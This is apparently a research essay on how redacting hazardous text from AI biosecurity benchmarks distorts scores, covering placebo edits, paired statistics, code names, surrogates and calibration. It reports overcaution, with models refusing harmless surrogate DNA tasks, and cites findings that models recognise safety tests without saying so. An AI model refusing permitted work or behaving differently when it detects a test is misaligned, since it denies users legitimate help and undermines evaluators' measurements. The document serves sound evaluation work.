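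Stronger models are better at telling tests from real use, at least when asked to. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed four frontier models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated safety audit and one from real use. The models rated the audit as more realistic only 1% to 14% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. For models like these, a redaction mark may add little evidence, because much else in the prompt already shows that it is a test. A mark probably also adds little to a multiple-choice question, which looks like part of an exam anyway. It seems more likely to matter in an agent task whose files otherwise look like those of a working laboratory, although real documents sometimes contain redactions too.

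A model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it took a redacted item for a real request. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared an internal signal of being tested with what six open models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of recognition, and the correlation between the signal and the written statements never exceeded 0.19. The signal came from a probe and may partly reflect format, as Devbunova's did.

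## How to detect that an edit changed the score

When a model does worse on redacted items, the cause may be the missing information, the brackets that mark the redactions, the shorter text or a refusal. The score alone can't show which, but an evaluator can separate most of these causes by giving each model several versions of every item and comparing the results item by item.

### Four versions of every item

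The table shows a basic design, with the yeast item as the example.

| Version | What the model receives | Yeast item |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The whole item | All the notes, the question and the options |
| Redacted | The item without its hazardous text | "80 °C" becomes "[REDACTED]" |
| Placebo-redacted | The item without an equal amount of harmless, unneeded text | "baker's" becomes "[REDACTED]" and "80 °C" stays |
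| Question removed | The options alone | Only A to D |

The edit effect is the redacted score minus the intact score, and it includes every way the edit changed the score. The only assumption is that nothing else changed between the two runs.

The placebo score minus the intact score measures the effect of editing itself, such as leaving an odd bracket in the middle of a sentence. This assumes that the item didn't need the harmless text, and that removing it disturbs the item's form as much as removing the hazardous text does. The redacted score minus the placebo score then measures the effect of losing the hazardous text.

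The version with the question removed shows how often the model can guess the right answer from the options alone, which on WMDP's biology questions can be twice as often as chance. If the model's score on the redacted version is close to this baseline, the remaining question text is hardly helping it. The baseline is approximate because part of a question may prompt different guesses than no question. Open-answer and agent tasks have no options, so the evaluator can instead keep the final instruction and remove the notes and files.

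Each version needs a fresh session, because a model that still has the intact item in its context can use it to fill in the redacted text. The harness should also separately count wrong answers, model refusals, filter blocks and runs that hit a limit.

Without those counts, refusals can make a damaging edit look harmless. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at an ABC-Bench task about evading the screening of DNA orders. If these models also refused every attempt at a redacted version, the edit effect would be zero, however badly the redaction had damaged the task.

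### Making a placebo that works

It is hard to find text that a test item doesn't need. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, ran into this problem with two models that predict whether a conference will accept a scientific paper. They deleted the paragraphs that reported one of a paper's results. As a placebo, they deleted background text of about the same length from the same paper. Across 93 papers, neither model's scores differed detectably between the two deletions.

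That is weak evidence that the models ignore results, because both edits had flaws. One of the researchers checked 20 of the result deletions by hand and judged six invalid. All six made the paper incoherent, for example by leaving an empty heading or an incorrect count of experiments. The placebo may also have made the papers worse, since reviewers care whether a paper covers earlier work.

The same mistakes can happen with hazardous items. For example, deleting step 4 from a laboratory protocol can leave a later instruction to "repeat step 4" that refers to a missing step. Someone who knows the subject should read the redacted and placebo versions side by side and check that they are about equally damaged.

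The same editor should make both the real and the placebo edits, so an evaluator who has a language model rewrite hazardous items should have it make the placebo edits too. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* tested a model on pictures from which an AI image editor had removed an object. As a placebo, the 2026 study also ran the same 500 pictures through the editor with an instruction to preserve their content. The model still changed its answer on 3.6% of these. Removing an object shifted the model's answer probabilities by 0.061 more than the placebo did, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.042 to 0.081. The editor's side effects therefore explain only part of the shift.

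A placebo can't show whether the redaction hid anything. To test that, an evaluator could borrow a check from *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), which used a language model to remove the order of events from medical notes. A program searched each edited text for leftover dates and time words, and the model, in a separate call, tried to work out the order from what remained. If it succeeded after the obvious clues were gone, the edit went into a separate group. Hazardous items need the same grouping, because the average effect of an edit may be small when some items still reveal the hidden information. The model that edited and judged the notes came from the same family as the system under test, so a different model might have found clues that it missed.

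*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, includes a placebo that keeps the prompt's layout but pairs each task with error information from a different task. As a similar control, an evaluator could fill the gap in a redacted item with a passage from another item, to see whether the model needs the right passage or does better with any passage. This works only if the borrowed passage doesn't contradict the rest of the item.

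### An example with 400 items

The figures in this example are invented. A model answers 400 items and gets 248 right (62%) in the intact version, 200 (50%) in the redacted version and 228 (57%) in the version with the placebo edit. The next table pairs its intact and redacted results.

| | Right when redacted | Wrong when redacted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when intact | 178 | 70 | 248 |
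| Wrong when intact | 22 | 130 | 152 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The model lost 70 items and gained 22, a net loss of 48, which is 12% of 400. To find the uncertainty, count each lost item as −1, each gained item as +1 and the others as 0. The average is −48/400 = −0.12 and the average of the squares is 92/400 = 0.23, so the variance is 0.23 − 0.12² = 0.2156. The standard error, which measures how far the result would typically vary with a different sample of items, is

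√(0.2156/400) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 12 points, from about 7.5 to 16.5.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two versions of the same items. If the evaluator treated the 62% and 50% as scores on unrelated sets of items, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the interval would be about 5 to 19 points.

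McNemar's test asks whether the losses and gains are too uneven to be chance. If the edit had no effect, about half of the 92 changed items should go each way. The statistic is the square of the difference between losses and gains, divided by their sum:

(70 − 22)² / (70 + 22) = 2304/92 ≈ 25

With no real effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in 20, and it exceeds 25 less than once in a million.

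The placebo edit lowered the score by 5 points (62 − 57), and removing the content lowered it by another 7 (57 − 50). If the model got 46 items right unedited but wrong with the placebo edit, and 26 the other way round, the same calculation puts the placebo edit's effect between 1 and 9 points. If it got 60 items right with the placebo edit but wrong with the redaction, and 32 the other way round, the effect of removing the content is between about 2 and 12 points. The evaluator can be fairly confident that both effects exist, but can't tell which is larger.

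The split into 5 and 7 also assumes that the two effects add. They may overlap, because either the bracket or the missing fact alone could make the model fail the same item. If this is true of every item the model fails because of the bracket, the missing fact alone would lower the score by the full 12 points. The effects may also reinforce each other. If the model can answer some items despite a bracket or a missing fact but not both, the missing fact alone would lower the score by less than 7 points.

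If the model gets 36% with the question removed, its intact score of 62% is 26 points above that floor and its redacted score of 50% is 14 points above it. The 12-point drop is therefore nearly half of what the model gained from reading the question, a more serious loss than it looks from the raw scores.

The 22 gains are odd, since removing information shouldn't help. The model may have refused some of these items when they were intact. If it refused 15 of them, and none of the losses was a refusal, then on items it attempted in both versions the model lost 70 and gained only 7. The overall drop of 48 items would then understate the damage from the edit.

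### Chance and related items

Chance could also explain the gains. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change from run to run. If the model answered the intact items twice and 40 results changed, about 20 each way, the 22 gains would be roughly what chance produces without any edit.

Comparing the intact version with itself is a null test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes its null test from an earlier method by Kaplan, which also included positive controls, or changes that researchers already know should have an effect. In a test of redaction, a positive control could remove every clue to the answer. If the score stayed the same, the test couldn't detect the damage the evaluator was looking for.

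Yang and Wang ran their planned tests at reduced numerical precision, and rounding errors obscured the small changes in score. When they repeated the tests at full precision, even adding a single space to a paper moved the scores about half as much as rewriting a paragraph did.

Running the model several times on each version of an item reduces the noise in the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise, but Wang found that this is usually the larger of the two when researchers compare models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if each is run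 once and the results are unpaired. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Both methods should help in much the same way when comparing one model's results on two versions of an item.

Temperature controls the randomness of a model's answers. Miller advises against setting it to zero instead of repeating runs, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase data noise. After repeated runs, the evaluator should average each item's change and use the standard error above, since McNemar's test takes only one result per version of each item.

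If five questions concern the same protocol, a single bad redaction can spoil all five, but the evaluator has learned about only one protocol. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large after allowing for the grouping. The same ratio in the invented example would widen the interval to between about −2 and 26 points, and the evaluator could no longer be sure that the edit had any effect. DROP is an extreme case, with about 16 questions per passage, but evaluators should treat each group as one unit in any test that reuses protocols or files.

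Evaluators who want to show that an edit doesn't change the score need even more data. A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small, so they should decide in advance how large a change they will ignore. If the results on 23% of items change, as in the example, they would need about 980 items to get an interval of 3 points either side of zero, even if gains and losses balanced exactly. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are far smaller. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes a private 33-question bioweapons test mentioned in the report on Claude Opus 4. With 33 items and the same rate of change, a 12-point drop would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

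### Does the edit affect some models more?

The difference between two models' edit effects is the model-by-edit interaction, and it shows whether the edit can change their ranking. Suppose a second invented model falls from 58% to 53% on the same 400 items, losing 50 and gaining 30. The original model's loss is 7 points larger, which turns its 4-point lead into a 3-point deficit. If the two models' changes are independent, the standard error of the interaction is

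√(2.3² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.2 points

The interval runs from about 0.7 to 13.3 points, so the edit probably lowers the original model's score more, but the extra drop could be less than one point.

An interaction in points doesn't always mean that the edit is unfair to one model, since a stronger model has more points to lose. Evaluators can use a logistic model instead:

log odds of a right answer = item + model + edit + (model × edit)

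The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The item term accounts for some items being harder than others, and the last term is the interaction. Checking the result in both points and log odds is worthwhile because an interaction may appear in only one of them.

Interactions take a lot of data to establish. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether written explanations helped two language models judge correctly. With genuine explanations, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 53.3% to 52.5%. This apparent interaction was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.33), even with 600 judgements, including some with placebo explanations.

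When an evaluator has too little data to measure interactions, testing the edit on one cheap model may not show how other models will react. In Yang and Wang's results, a simple classifier and one of their acceptance models ranked 1,667 papers in a similar order (correlation 0.73), but showed no detectable agreement on which paragraph rewrites improved a paper (−0.008). The rewrites changed the presentation and not the content, so this is only an analogy for redaction.

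A single model's reaction to an edit can also vary with the prompt. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B with questions about police reports, consumer complaints and hospital notes that were either redacted or had plausible text filling the gaps. Across 21 combinations of method and subject, filling the gaps raised the score in 12, lowered it in eight and left one unchanged. On police reports, it raised the score from 9.8 to 33.0 with the simplest prompt but changed it by less than 2 points with the three other prompting methods.

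The average effect across the three subjects was only about 2 points, because gains on police reports and hospital notes offset losses on consumer complaints. The filled-in text was mostly invented, since the original complaints and hospital notes were unavailable, so the study didn't compare redacted items with intact ones. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues kept only questions that the records could still answer in both versions, which is sensible for studying reasoning but excludes the items that redaction damages most.

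### Finding the items that an edit damaged

The average effect of editing doesn't show which items to repair. Educational testers look for differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of the same overall ability. Suppose two families of models do equally well on the rest of a test, but 80% of the models in one family and 30% in the other get a particular item right. That item depends on something besides overall ability, and an expert should find out what.

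Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the method to translated tests, with more than 100 language models as the test-takers. The simplest model they used gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When θ is 1 above b, the probability is 73%. If an edit raises b by 1, it falls to 50%.

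To put each language on a common scale with English, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors. They adjusted for overall difficulty using these anchors, then tested whether each remaining item had become harder or easier. Instability came from particular items rather than from whole languages. In a set of 250 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of an item's difficulty rank across languages ranged from about 3 places for the steadiest item to 92 for the least steady.

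An evaluator can treat a redacted test like a translated one and use the unedited items as anchors. This is most useful when different models took different versions, such as when older models took the intact test before it was redacted. The method needs many models, and repeated runs of one model are no substitute. A developer with six models would do better to look at each item's paired results.

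A flagged item isn't always faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 items from American school tests and found that many of the words linked to group differences reflected topics that the tests were meant to cover. Similarly, if a developer filtered hazardous biology out of a model's training data, hazardous items should be unusually hard for the model given its general ability. An evaluator who deleted those items as unfair would remove the part of the test that measures hazardous knowledge.

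### Testing both versions on people

Experts can show whether a redacted item is still answerable, but only if they haven't already read the removed text, such as "80 °C". Each expert should therefore see only one version of each item. Half of the experts, chosen at random, get the odd-numbered items intact and the even-numbered ones redacted, and the rest get the reverse.

If the experts' scores fall about as much as the model's, the edit has probably made the items harder for everyone. If only the model's score falls, the experts may have known the missing fact, or the bracket may have confused the model. Asking the experts what text they assumed the bracket replaced helps distinguish these explanations.

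Such tests take a lot of expert time. Liu and colleagues' experts spent 175 hours on the three tasks in ABC-Bench, and between 9 and 13 people completed each one. Splitting the nine who did the laboratory-robot task between two versions would leave four or five on each, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Low scores also leave little room for a drop. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* cites an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists answering Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities, with internet access. A redaction that removed a third of those right answers would lower the score by only about 7 percentage points. Having two experts read both versions and mark any redacted item that lacks a necessary fact or has gained a second correct answer is cheaper than comparing scores, and often more useful.

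### When only cleared staff may see the intact items

Only someone with permission to handle the intact items can run comparisons against them. The placebo version is just as sensitive because it still contains the hazardous text. The options-only version may be too, if the options are hazardous.

Cleared staff can run all the versions and publish only the counts. An outsider can recalculate the edit effect, its interval and McNemar's statistic from the four numbers inside the paired table (178, 70, 22 and 130) without learning anything about any item. Outsiders would also need counts of refusals, and results by group if the items are related. The model should run inside the secure system, since a public service might keep copies of the prompts. For a commercial model, that requires the developer's help.

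If cleared staff have time for only 100 of the 400 items, they should choose them at random. The standard error would double, and a 12-point drop would have an interval of about 3 to 21 points. That is enough to show that the edit lowered the score, but the interval is too wide to use for correcting the score.

Evaluators without cleared staff have weaker options. They can apply the same redaction rules to harmless items with the same structure, such as the yeast item, and measure the edit effect there. The result is not a reliable guide to the hazardous items if models handle the harmless subject differently. Evaluators can also mask an extra piece of harmless text in the redacted items. The further change in score shows how sensitive the model is to one more redaction marker, although the original redactions have already damaged the item.

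Test writers already publish some of what outsiders need. Zhu and colleagues plan to release BioDisclose's scoring rules, analysis code, redacted templates and overall results, while restricting access to sensitive material. A release like this could easily include paired counts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends publishing one example question from a private test. Publishing a harmless example in its intact, redacted and placebo versions would also let outsiders judge the editing.

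### Has anyone compared intact and redacted hazardous items?

Searches of preprints and the open web found no study that compares models' scores on the same hazardous items with and without redaction. One may exist in a medical journal or a classified report.

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tested a model with short descriptions of categories of biological request and with explicit prompts. For hazardous categories, the model hedged on every description, but it refused 67% of the explicit prompts and complied with the other 33%. For harmless biology, it hedged on 30% of the descriptions and refused none, while it hedged on none of the explicit prompts and refused 16%. This is direct evidence that describing a hazard abstractly can change how a model responds. The study doesn't measure how an edit affects ability, because the two sets of prompts weren't matched item by item and it recorded whether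 the model complied, not whether its answers were correct.

The 122 sensitive questions that Li and colleagues removed from WMDP would suit a direct test. A cleared team could run the original questions, redacted versions and placebo versions. If results changed as often as in the invented example, a 12-point drop on the 122 questions would have an interval of about 4 to 20 points. So 122 questions could show whether redaction has a large effect, but would probably miss a 5-point effect.

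## Methods of controlled redaction and what each holds constant

If an edit has damaged a test, an evaluator can try controlled redaction, which removes hazardous content while keeping some other feature of the item the same, such as its length, its reasoning or its balance of options. No method keeps everything the same, because the hazardous content usually contributes to what the item tests.

*RedacBench* results on emails and essays show how hard it is to remove only sensitive information. Keyword masking kept 73% to 85% of the harmless statements but removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive ones. The setup that removed the most sensitive statements had a model rewrite each text twice, but it kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. Redacting a test item in these ways may remove harmless statements that the solver needs.

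### Neutral text of equal length

The evaluator replaces the hazardous passage with a harmless one that has the same number of tokens. The new passage must fit the grammar, have no bearing on the answer and agree with the rest of the item. In the yeast item, where the student adds yeast to flask 1 at 80 °C and it never bubbles, the sentence about flask 1 could become:

> She adds baker's yeast to flask 1 while the radio is on next door.

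This edit removes the temperature by replacing seven words with seven others, so the item keeps its length and layout, and no bracket interrupts the sentence. An evaluator who also runs a bracketed version can attribute any difference between the two scores to the form of the edit, because both versions remove the same fact. As in the bracketed version, the item's other clues still reveal the heat, so a real redaction would have to replace those too.

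Neutral text also hides the fact that something is missing. A solver who sees a bracket knows there is a gap, but one who reads neutral text about a radio may think the notes are complete or treat the radio as a clue. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o mini, an older model, that its prompts were anonymised and that some context might be missing, and its scores on three benchmarks hardly changed. An agent that can search for missing details might benefit more from such a notice.

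The filler experiments described earlier give some support to neutral sentences, but they padded items that had lost nothing.

### Consistent code names

Here the evaluator lists every name for a sensitive substance or organism, including abbreviations and file names, and replaces each with the same code throughout. Suppose the secret in the yeast item is now the organism:

> Notes: A student boils sugar water and pours it into two flasks. She adds Organism Q to flask 1 while the water is at 80 °C. She lets flask 2 cool to 30 °C, then adds Organism Q from the same packet. Both flasks stand at 30 °C overnight. By morning, flask 2 is bubbling and flask 1 is not.
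>
> Question: Why is flask 1 not bubbling?
>
> A. The Organism Q in the packet was dead.
> B. The water held too little sugar.
> C. The hot water killed Organism Q.
> D. The flasks stood in too cold a place overnight.

The solver can still see that both flasks got the same organism, and so can compare them. But the packet, the sugar and the bubbles all point to yeast, so the code hides very little. The code also leaves the whole procedure in place, and in a hazardous item the procedure might be the dangerous part.

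Scores can drop a lot when redaction makes it hard to tell one entity from another. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, Deußer and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original names, 0.70 with codes such as "LOC-1", 0.58 with categories such as "[CITY]", and 0.52 with the same redaction mark for every name. Part of the codes' advantage may come from the scoring, because the researchers could translate a code in an answer back into the original name.

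Codes fail when the question is about the named thing itself. In one school science question, the anonymisation tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with codes, and the model could no longer identify which option described a solar eclipse. Codes for quantities also hide which one is larger. In another question, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, but with both amounts replaced by codes, the model concluded that the euro had fallen. An evaluator who hides temperatures should therefore at least show which one is higher.

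A code can also give away too much if it resembles a real name. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on invented drugs such as "dimicillin", which has the ending of a real family of antibiotics. The models often treated these as real members of the family, and sometimes did so even with "tablecillin". An arbitrary code avoids this leak but also removes the drug's class, which anyone who had the real name could work out. The evaluator has to decide whether the imagined attacker would know the class and, if so, include it in the code by writing "Antibiotic Q" instead of "Compound Q".

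A small drop in score after renaming doesn't prove that the item supplies everything the solver needs. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026) reports that a small Olmo 3 model answered questions about 51% to 59% of the real drugs much as it answered questions about made-up words. Renaming those drugs would barely lower the model's score, because it got so little information from their names.

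### Do models still depend on names?

Replacing a name with a synonym tests the effect of renaming without removing any information. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic drug names with brand names, such as Advil for ibuprofen, in 726 questions from two medical benchmarks. Of 23 models, 21 did worse, and the average loss was about 4 points. Ignorance of the brand names can't explain the larger models' losses, because most of those models matched over 97% of the pairs when asked directly. Some individual scores look odd, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 97% on the original questions, while the stronger GPT-4o got 90%.

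Automatic swaps also broke many questions, which two physicians had to find and remove. In some, the brand name of a skin treatment had replaced an intravenous drug. In others, the "drug" was something the body makes, such as insulin. A program that assigns code names to toxins or organisms could easily make similar mistakes.

Synonyms may cause less trouble now. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), switching between professional and everyday medical terms lowered open models' scores by 1.8 points on average and did not lower GPT-4.1-Nano's. But these were small models, and everyday terms aren't brand names, so it is unclear whether the strongest current models still have trouble with drug names.

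Replacing real names with invented ones still greatly reduced the accuracy of at least one recent model. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct errors in tables, including film entries that gave a range of years instead of one year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the right year for 91% of the films under their real names, but for only 18% under invented names. The ranges were still there, and taking the middle year would have been right in 167 of 190 cases. The model had apparently been remembering the films instead of using the pattern in the table.

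Other recent studies found smaller effects. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on mock politeness, gave the characters in 508 questions consistent new names. A program checked that every replacement was reversible, two models checked the meaning, and the study dropped 17 items that depended on the names or couldn't be fixed. Four of the five models tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, although the dialogue and plot were still there. *STAGE* (2026), which tests models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on full film screenplays, reports only small and uncertain effects from changing the names, whereas removing the screenplay lowered accuracy by 41.7 to 51.6 points. Renaming may have had little effect because the models didn't need the names, or because they recognised the films from their plots.

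Names probably matter most when they let a model recall something that the test item doesn't supply. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built two sets of documents with the same facts and sentences, one with real names and one with invented ones. For example, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and almost zero on questions with invented ones. When the prompt contained all the documents needed, the models did as well or slightly better with the invented names.

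Code names are fairly safe to use in a hazardous item that tests reasoning from data supplied in the question. But if the item is meant to test what the model knows about a particular pathogen, a code name hides which pathogen it is, so the item no longer measures that knowledge.

### A harmless surrogate with the same structure

To build a surrogate, the evaluator writes out the steps of the dangerous task, the tools it needs and the places where a solver could go wrong, then finds a harmless task that matches. The earlier version of the yeast item with table salt is one example. This one leaves biology altogether:

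> Notes: A cook takes six eggs from one box and puts three whites in each of two bowls. She lets some yolk fall into bowl 1 but keeps bowl 2 free of it. She whisks both bowls for five minutes in the same kitchen. Bowl 2 foams and bowl 1 does not.
>
> Question: Why does bowl 1 not foam?
>
> A. The eggs in the box were stale.
> B. Bowl 1 held too few whites.
> C. The yolk stopped the foam.
> D. The kitchen was too cold.

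As in the original, a solver can rule out A, B and D by comparing the two cases. The format and scoring are also the same. The knowledge that offers a shortcut to the answer is now about fat and foam instead of heat and yeast.

Surrogates should be true as well as harmless, because if an evaluator keeps the original subject and alters a fact about it, models may answer from memory instead. When Yang and colleagues gave well-known films the wrong directors in a table, commercial models changed 68% to 100% of them towards the real ones. Some models still changed up to 40% when instructed to rely on the table.

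Because a surrogate is harmless, evaluators can test it in a real laboratory. Liu and colleagues did this with their robot task, which uses a standard DNA-joining method that someone assembling a dangerous sequence would also need. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's control scripts from the kit's instructions and photographs of the work surface. A human assistant ran the scripts and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced DNA with the expected sequence, a better success rate than in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model often failed to check its own work in the simulator, but had to correct its scripts in the laboratory when they produced errors.

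Surrogates based on common techniques are easy for models, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the simulated robot task, on which human experts averaged 0.20, so the task can no longer separate the strongest models. Models did worst on the only task in the benchmark without a published protocol. A surrogate based on well-documented laboratory work may therefore overstate how well a model would handle an undocumented step. Models also sometimes refuse harmless surrogates. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in more than half of the samples when asked to design DNA fragments for the same standard technique, and its perfect score on that task excludes those refusals.

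A surrogate may also measure general ability more than anything specific to the hazard. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write instructions for common laboratory techniques, and the scores rose with the models' general reasoning ability. The models were older ones, with GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 at the top. If the same pattern holds for newer models, a surrogate could miss a gap in hazardous knowledge that a developer had deliberately created, as college biology questions did after unlearning on WMDP. Whether success on a surrogate predicts real harm is a separate question.

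### Editing the options and the text together

Redacting a passage can make a distractor obviously wrong or turn it into a second right answer. To prevent this, the evaluator edits the options and the surrounding text together. This method is called distractor-aware redaction here, but none of the cited studies describes an established procedure of that name. Editing distractors changes how easy an item is to guess, and editing text that the correct answer doesn't depend on can change how hard the item is to read.

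The evaluator first notes which facts make each option true or false, then applies the same change to those facts wherever they appear. If the secret in the yeast item is heat, the whole item might become:

> Notes: A student prepares sugar water and pours it into two flasks. She adds baker's yeast to flask 1 while the water is in state P. She brings flask 2 to state R, then adds yeast from the same packet. Both flasks stand in state R overnight. By morning, flask 2 is bubbling and flask 1 is not.
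>
> Question: Why is flask 1 not bubbling?
>
> A. The yeast in the packet was dead.
> B. The water held too little sugar.
> C. Water in state P killed the yeast.
> D. State R was wrong for yeast overnight.

Option D needs a code as well, or C would stand out as the only option with one. All three distractors are still false because flask 2 worked with the same yeast and sugar water on the same night. This version hides the heat much better than a bracket over "80 °C" did. But knowing that heat kills yeast no longer helps, so the item now tests only the ability to compare the flasks.

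An expert should then confirm that exactly one option is correct. The evaluator should also run the choice-only test on both versions, since a higher score on the edited options would mean the edit made the answer easier to guess.

There is little evidence on what happens without this care, but a medical question from the study by Deußer and colleagues gives an example. The tool replaced three of the four options with codes and left only "Microtubule monomeric protein" readable. The model said that it couldn't interpret the codes and leaned towards the readable option, so the edit had changed which option looked attractive. The researchers scored this answer as correct and called the improvement a coincidence, but their own example gives a different option as the right answer, so the score appears to be a mistake.

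### Disclosure in fixed steps

The evaluator can prepare several versions of an item, each revealing more of the hazardous information than the last. In the yeast item, the first version could omit all information about the temperature of flask 1. The next three could reveal, in turn, that flask 1 was hotter than flask 2, that it was above 60 °C, and that it was at 80 °C. The rest of the item stays the same. Each version needs a fresh session, and every model gets the same information in the same order.

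Scoring the model at each step shows how much help it needs. The security benchmarks described earlier use levels of this kind, with large differences between them. The last step is the intact item, so the method delays the hazard without removing it.

Stopping as soon as the model succeeds limits how much hazardous text people have to handle, but it inflates the score on multiple-choice items. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 68% chance of getting at least one of four steps right (1 − 0.75⁴). The evaluator should either run every step or count a success only if the model also succeeds at the later steps.

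Giving a model more information can increase the effect of an edit. Gu and colleagues found that, with GPT-5-mini, a single search for relevant documents widened the gap between real and invented names by 4.0 points, while alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2. The model found the right documents less often when the names were unfamiliar. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a score at one step predicts the score at the next.

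### Correcting the score by calibration

If an edit still changes the score, evaluators can try to correct for it. Cleared staff run a random sample of items in both versions and estimate the edit effect, E. They then apply it to the score on the full redacted set:

corrected score = redacted score − E

In the invented example with 400 items, the model scored 50% on the redacted set and E was −12 points, so the corrected score was 62%. If staff had run only 100 of the items in both versions, the corrected score could have been anywhere from 53% to 71%. With a threshold of 60%, the evaluator still couldn't have told whether to clear the model.

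In this example, the correction is hardly worth making, because the model's score on the 100 intact items that staff have already run would have a margin of about 9.5 points on its own, against 9 for the corrected score. Calibration helps more when the edit changes few results. If the model lost seven items in a hundred and gained one, the corrected score's margin would be about 5 points.

Reusing the correction for other models saves more work, because the intact items don't have to be run again, but a new model may have a different edit effect. Suppose the first model solves 60% of the intact items and can recover the missing information in 80% of those. It scores 48% on the redacted set, so E is −12 points. A new model that solves 90% of the intact items and recovers information at the same rate scores 72%. The old correction raises this to 84%, 6 points too low. Another new model that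 solves 60% but always recovers the missing information scores 60%, and the correction raises this to 72%, 12 points too high.

The drug-name swaps show how large such errors can be. Their effect on scores ranged from a gain of 4.07 points for Gemini 1 Pro to a loss of 8.55 for Phi-3-medium. Further training also changed the effect. Llama-3-8B fell from 60% to 53%, while a version with extra medical training fell from 85% to 70%. An evaluator who used the original Llama's 7-point drop to correct the second model's score would have estimated 77%, which is 8 points too low.

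A correction can also fail on a different topic or kind of task. The drug-name swaps lowered Llama-3-70B's score by 11.5 points on one medical benchmark and 2.4 on the other. In the study by Deußer and colleagues, code names lowered GPT-4o mini's score by at most 3 points on MuSR but by 48 on RGB, which asks questions about retrieved documents. Items averaged 67 names on MuSR and 79 on RGB, so the number of edits would not have predicted the difference. These examples all use harmless material, so they apply to hazardous tests only by analogy.

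The sample can cause the same problem if staff choose the items that are easiest to clear. Those are likely to be the least hazardous and most lightly redacted, so the estimated effect will probably be too small. It is safer to draw a new random sample from every topic for each important model, and to check the correction on some intact items that were not used to estimate it. If the corrected interval includes the threshold, cleared staff need to run more intact items before anyone relies on the result.

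### Comparing the five methods

The ratings of hazard and cost in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Method | What it holds constant | Residual hazard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length | Length, layout and the position of other facts | Low if no other clue reveals the missing fact | Low: writing the text and checking for contradictions |
| Consistent code names | Which thing is which, and the order of the steps | High if the procedure is dangerous or the context identifies the thing | Low to moderate: finding every name and checking each swap |
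| Harmless surrogate | Task structure, tools, format and scoring | Very low, though it may involve a general technique | High: experts must design and test a new task |
| Distractor-aware redaction | Number of right answers, and the reasons the distractors are wrong | Moderate: unedited steps may still be useful to an attacker | Moderate to high: expert review and a choice-only test |
| Disclosure in fixed steps | The rest of the item, and the information each model gets at each step | Rises with each step, to that of the intact item | High: several runs per item, with cleared staff for later steps |

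## What a score on a redacted test says about dangerous capability

However carefully an evaluator edits a test, somebody has to read the score and decide whether the model is dangerous. The usual argument for clearing a model goes from a low score on the edited items to a lack of the dangerous ability. It needs five premises:

1. The edited items need the same ability as the intact ones.
2. The evaluator knows how much the edit changed the score, or at least in which direction.
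3. The items that stayed in the test represent those that the writers dropped.
4. Refusals did not hold the score down.
5. Misuse would require the ability that the test measures.

A rule-in doesn't need the fourth premise, because it starts from a high score and refusals only lower scores. The fifth premise also changes. A rule-out requires the tested ability to be necessary for misuse, so that a model without it can't help much, while a rule-in requires the ability to be close to sufficient.

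### Low scores and high scores fail differently

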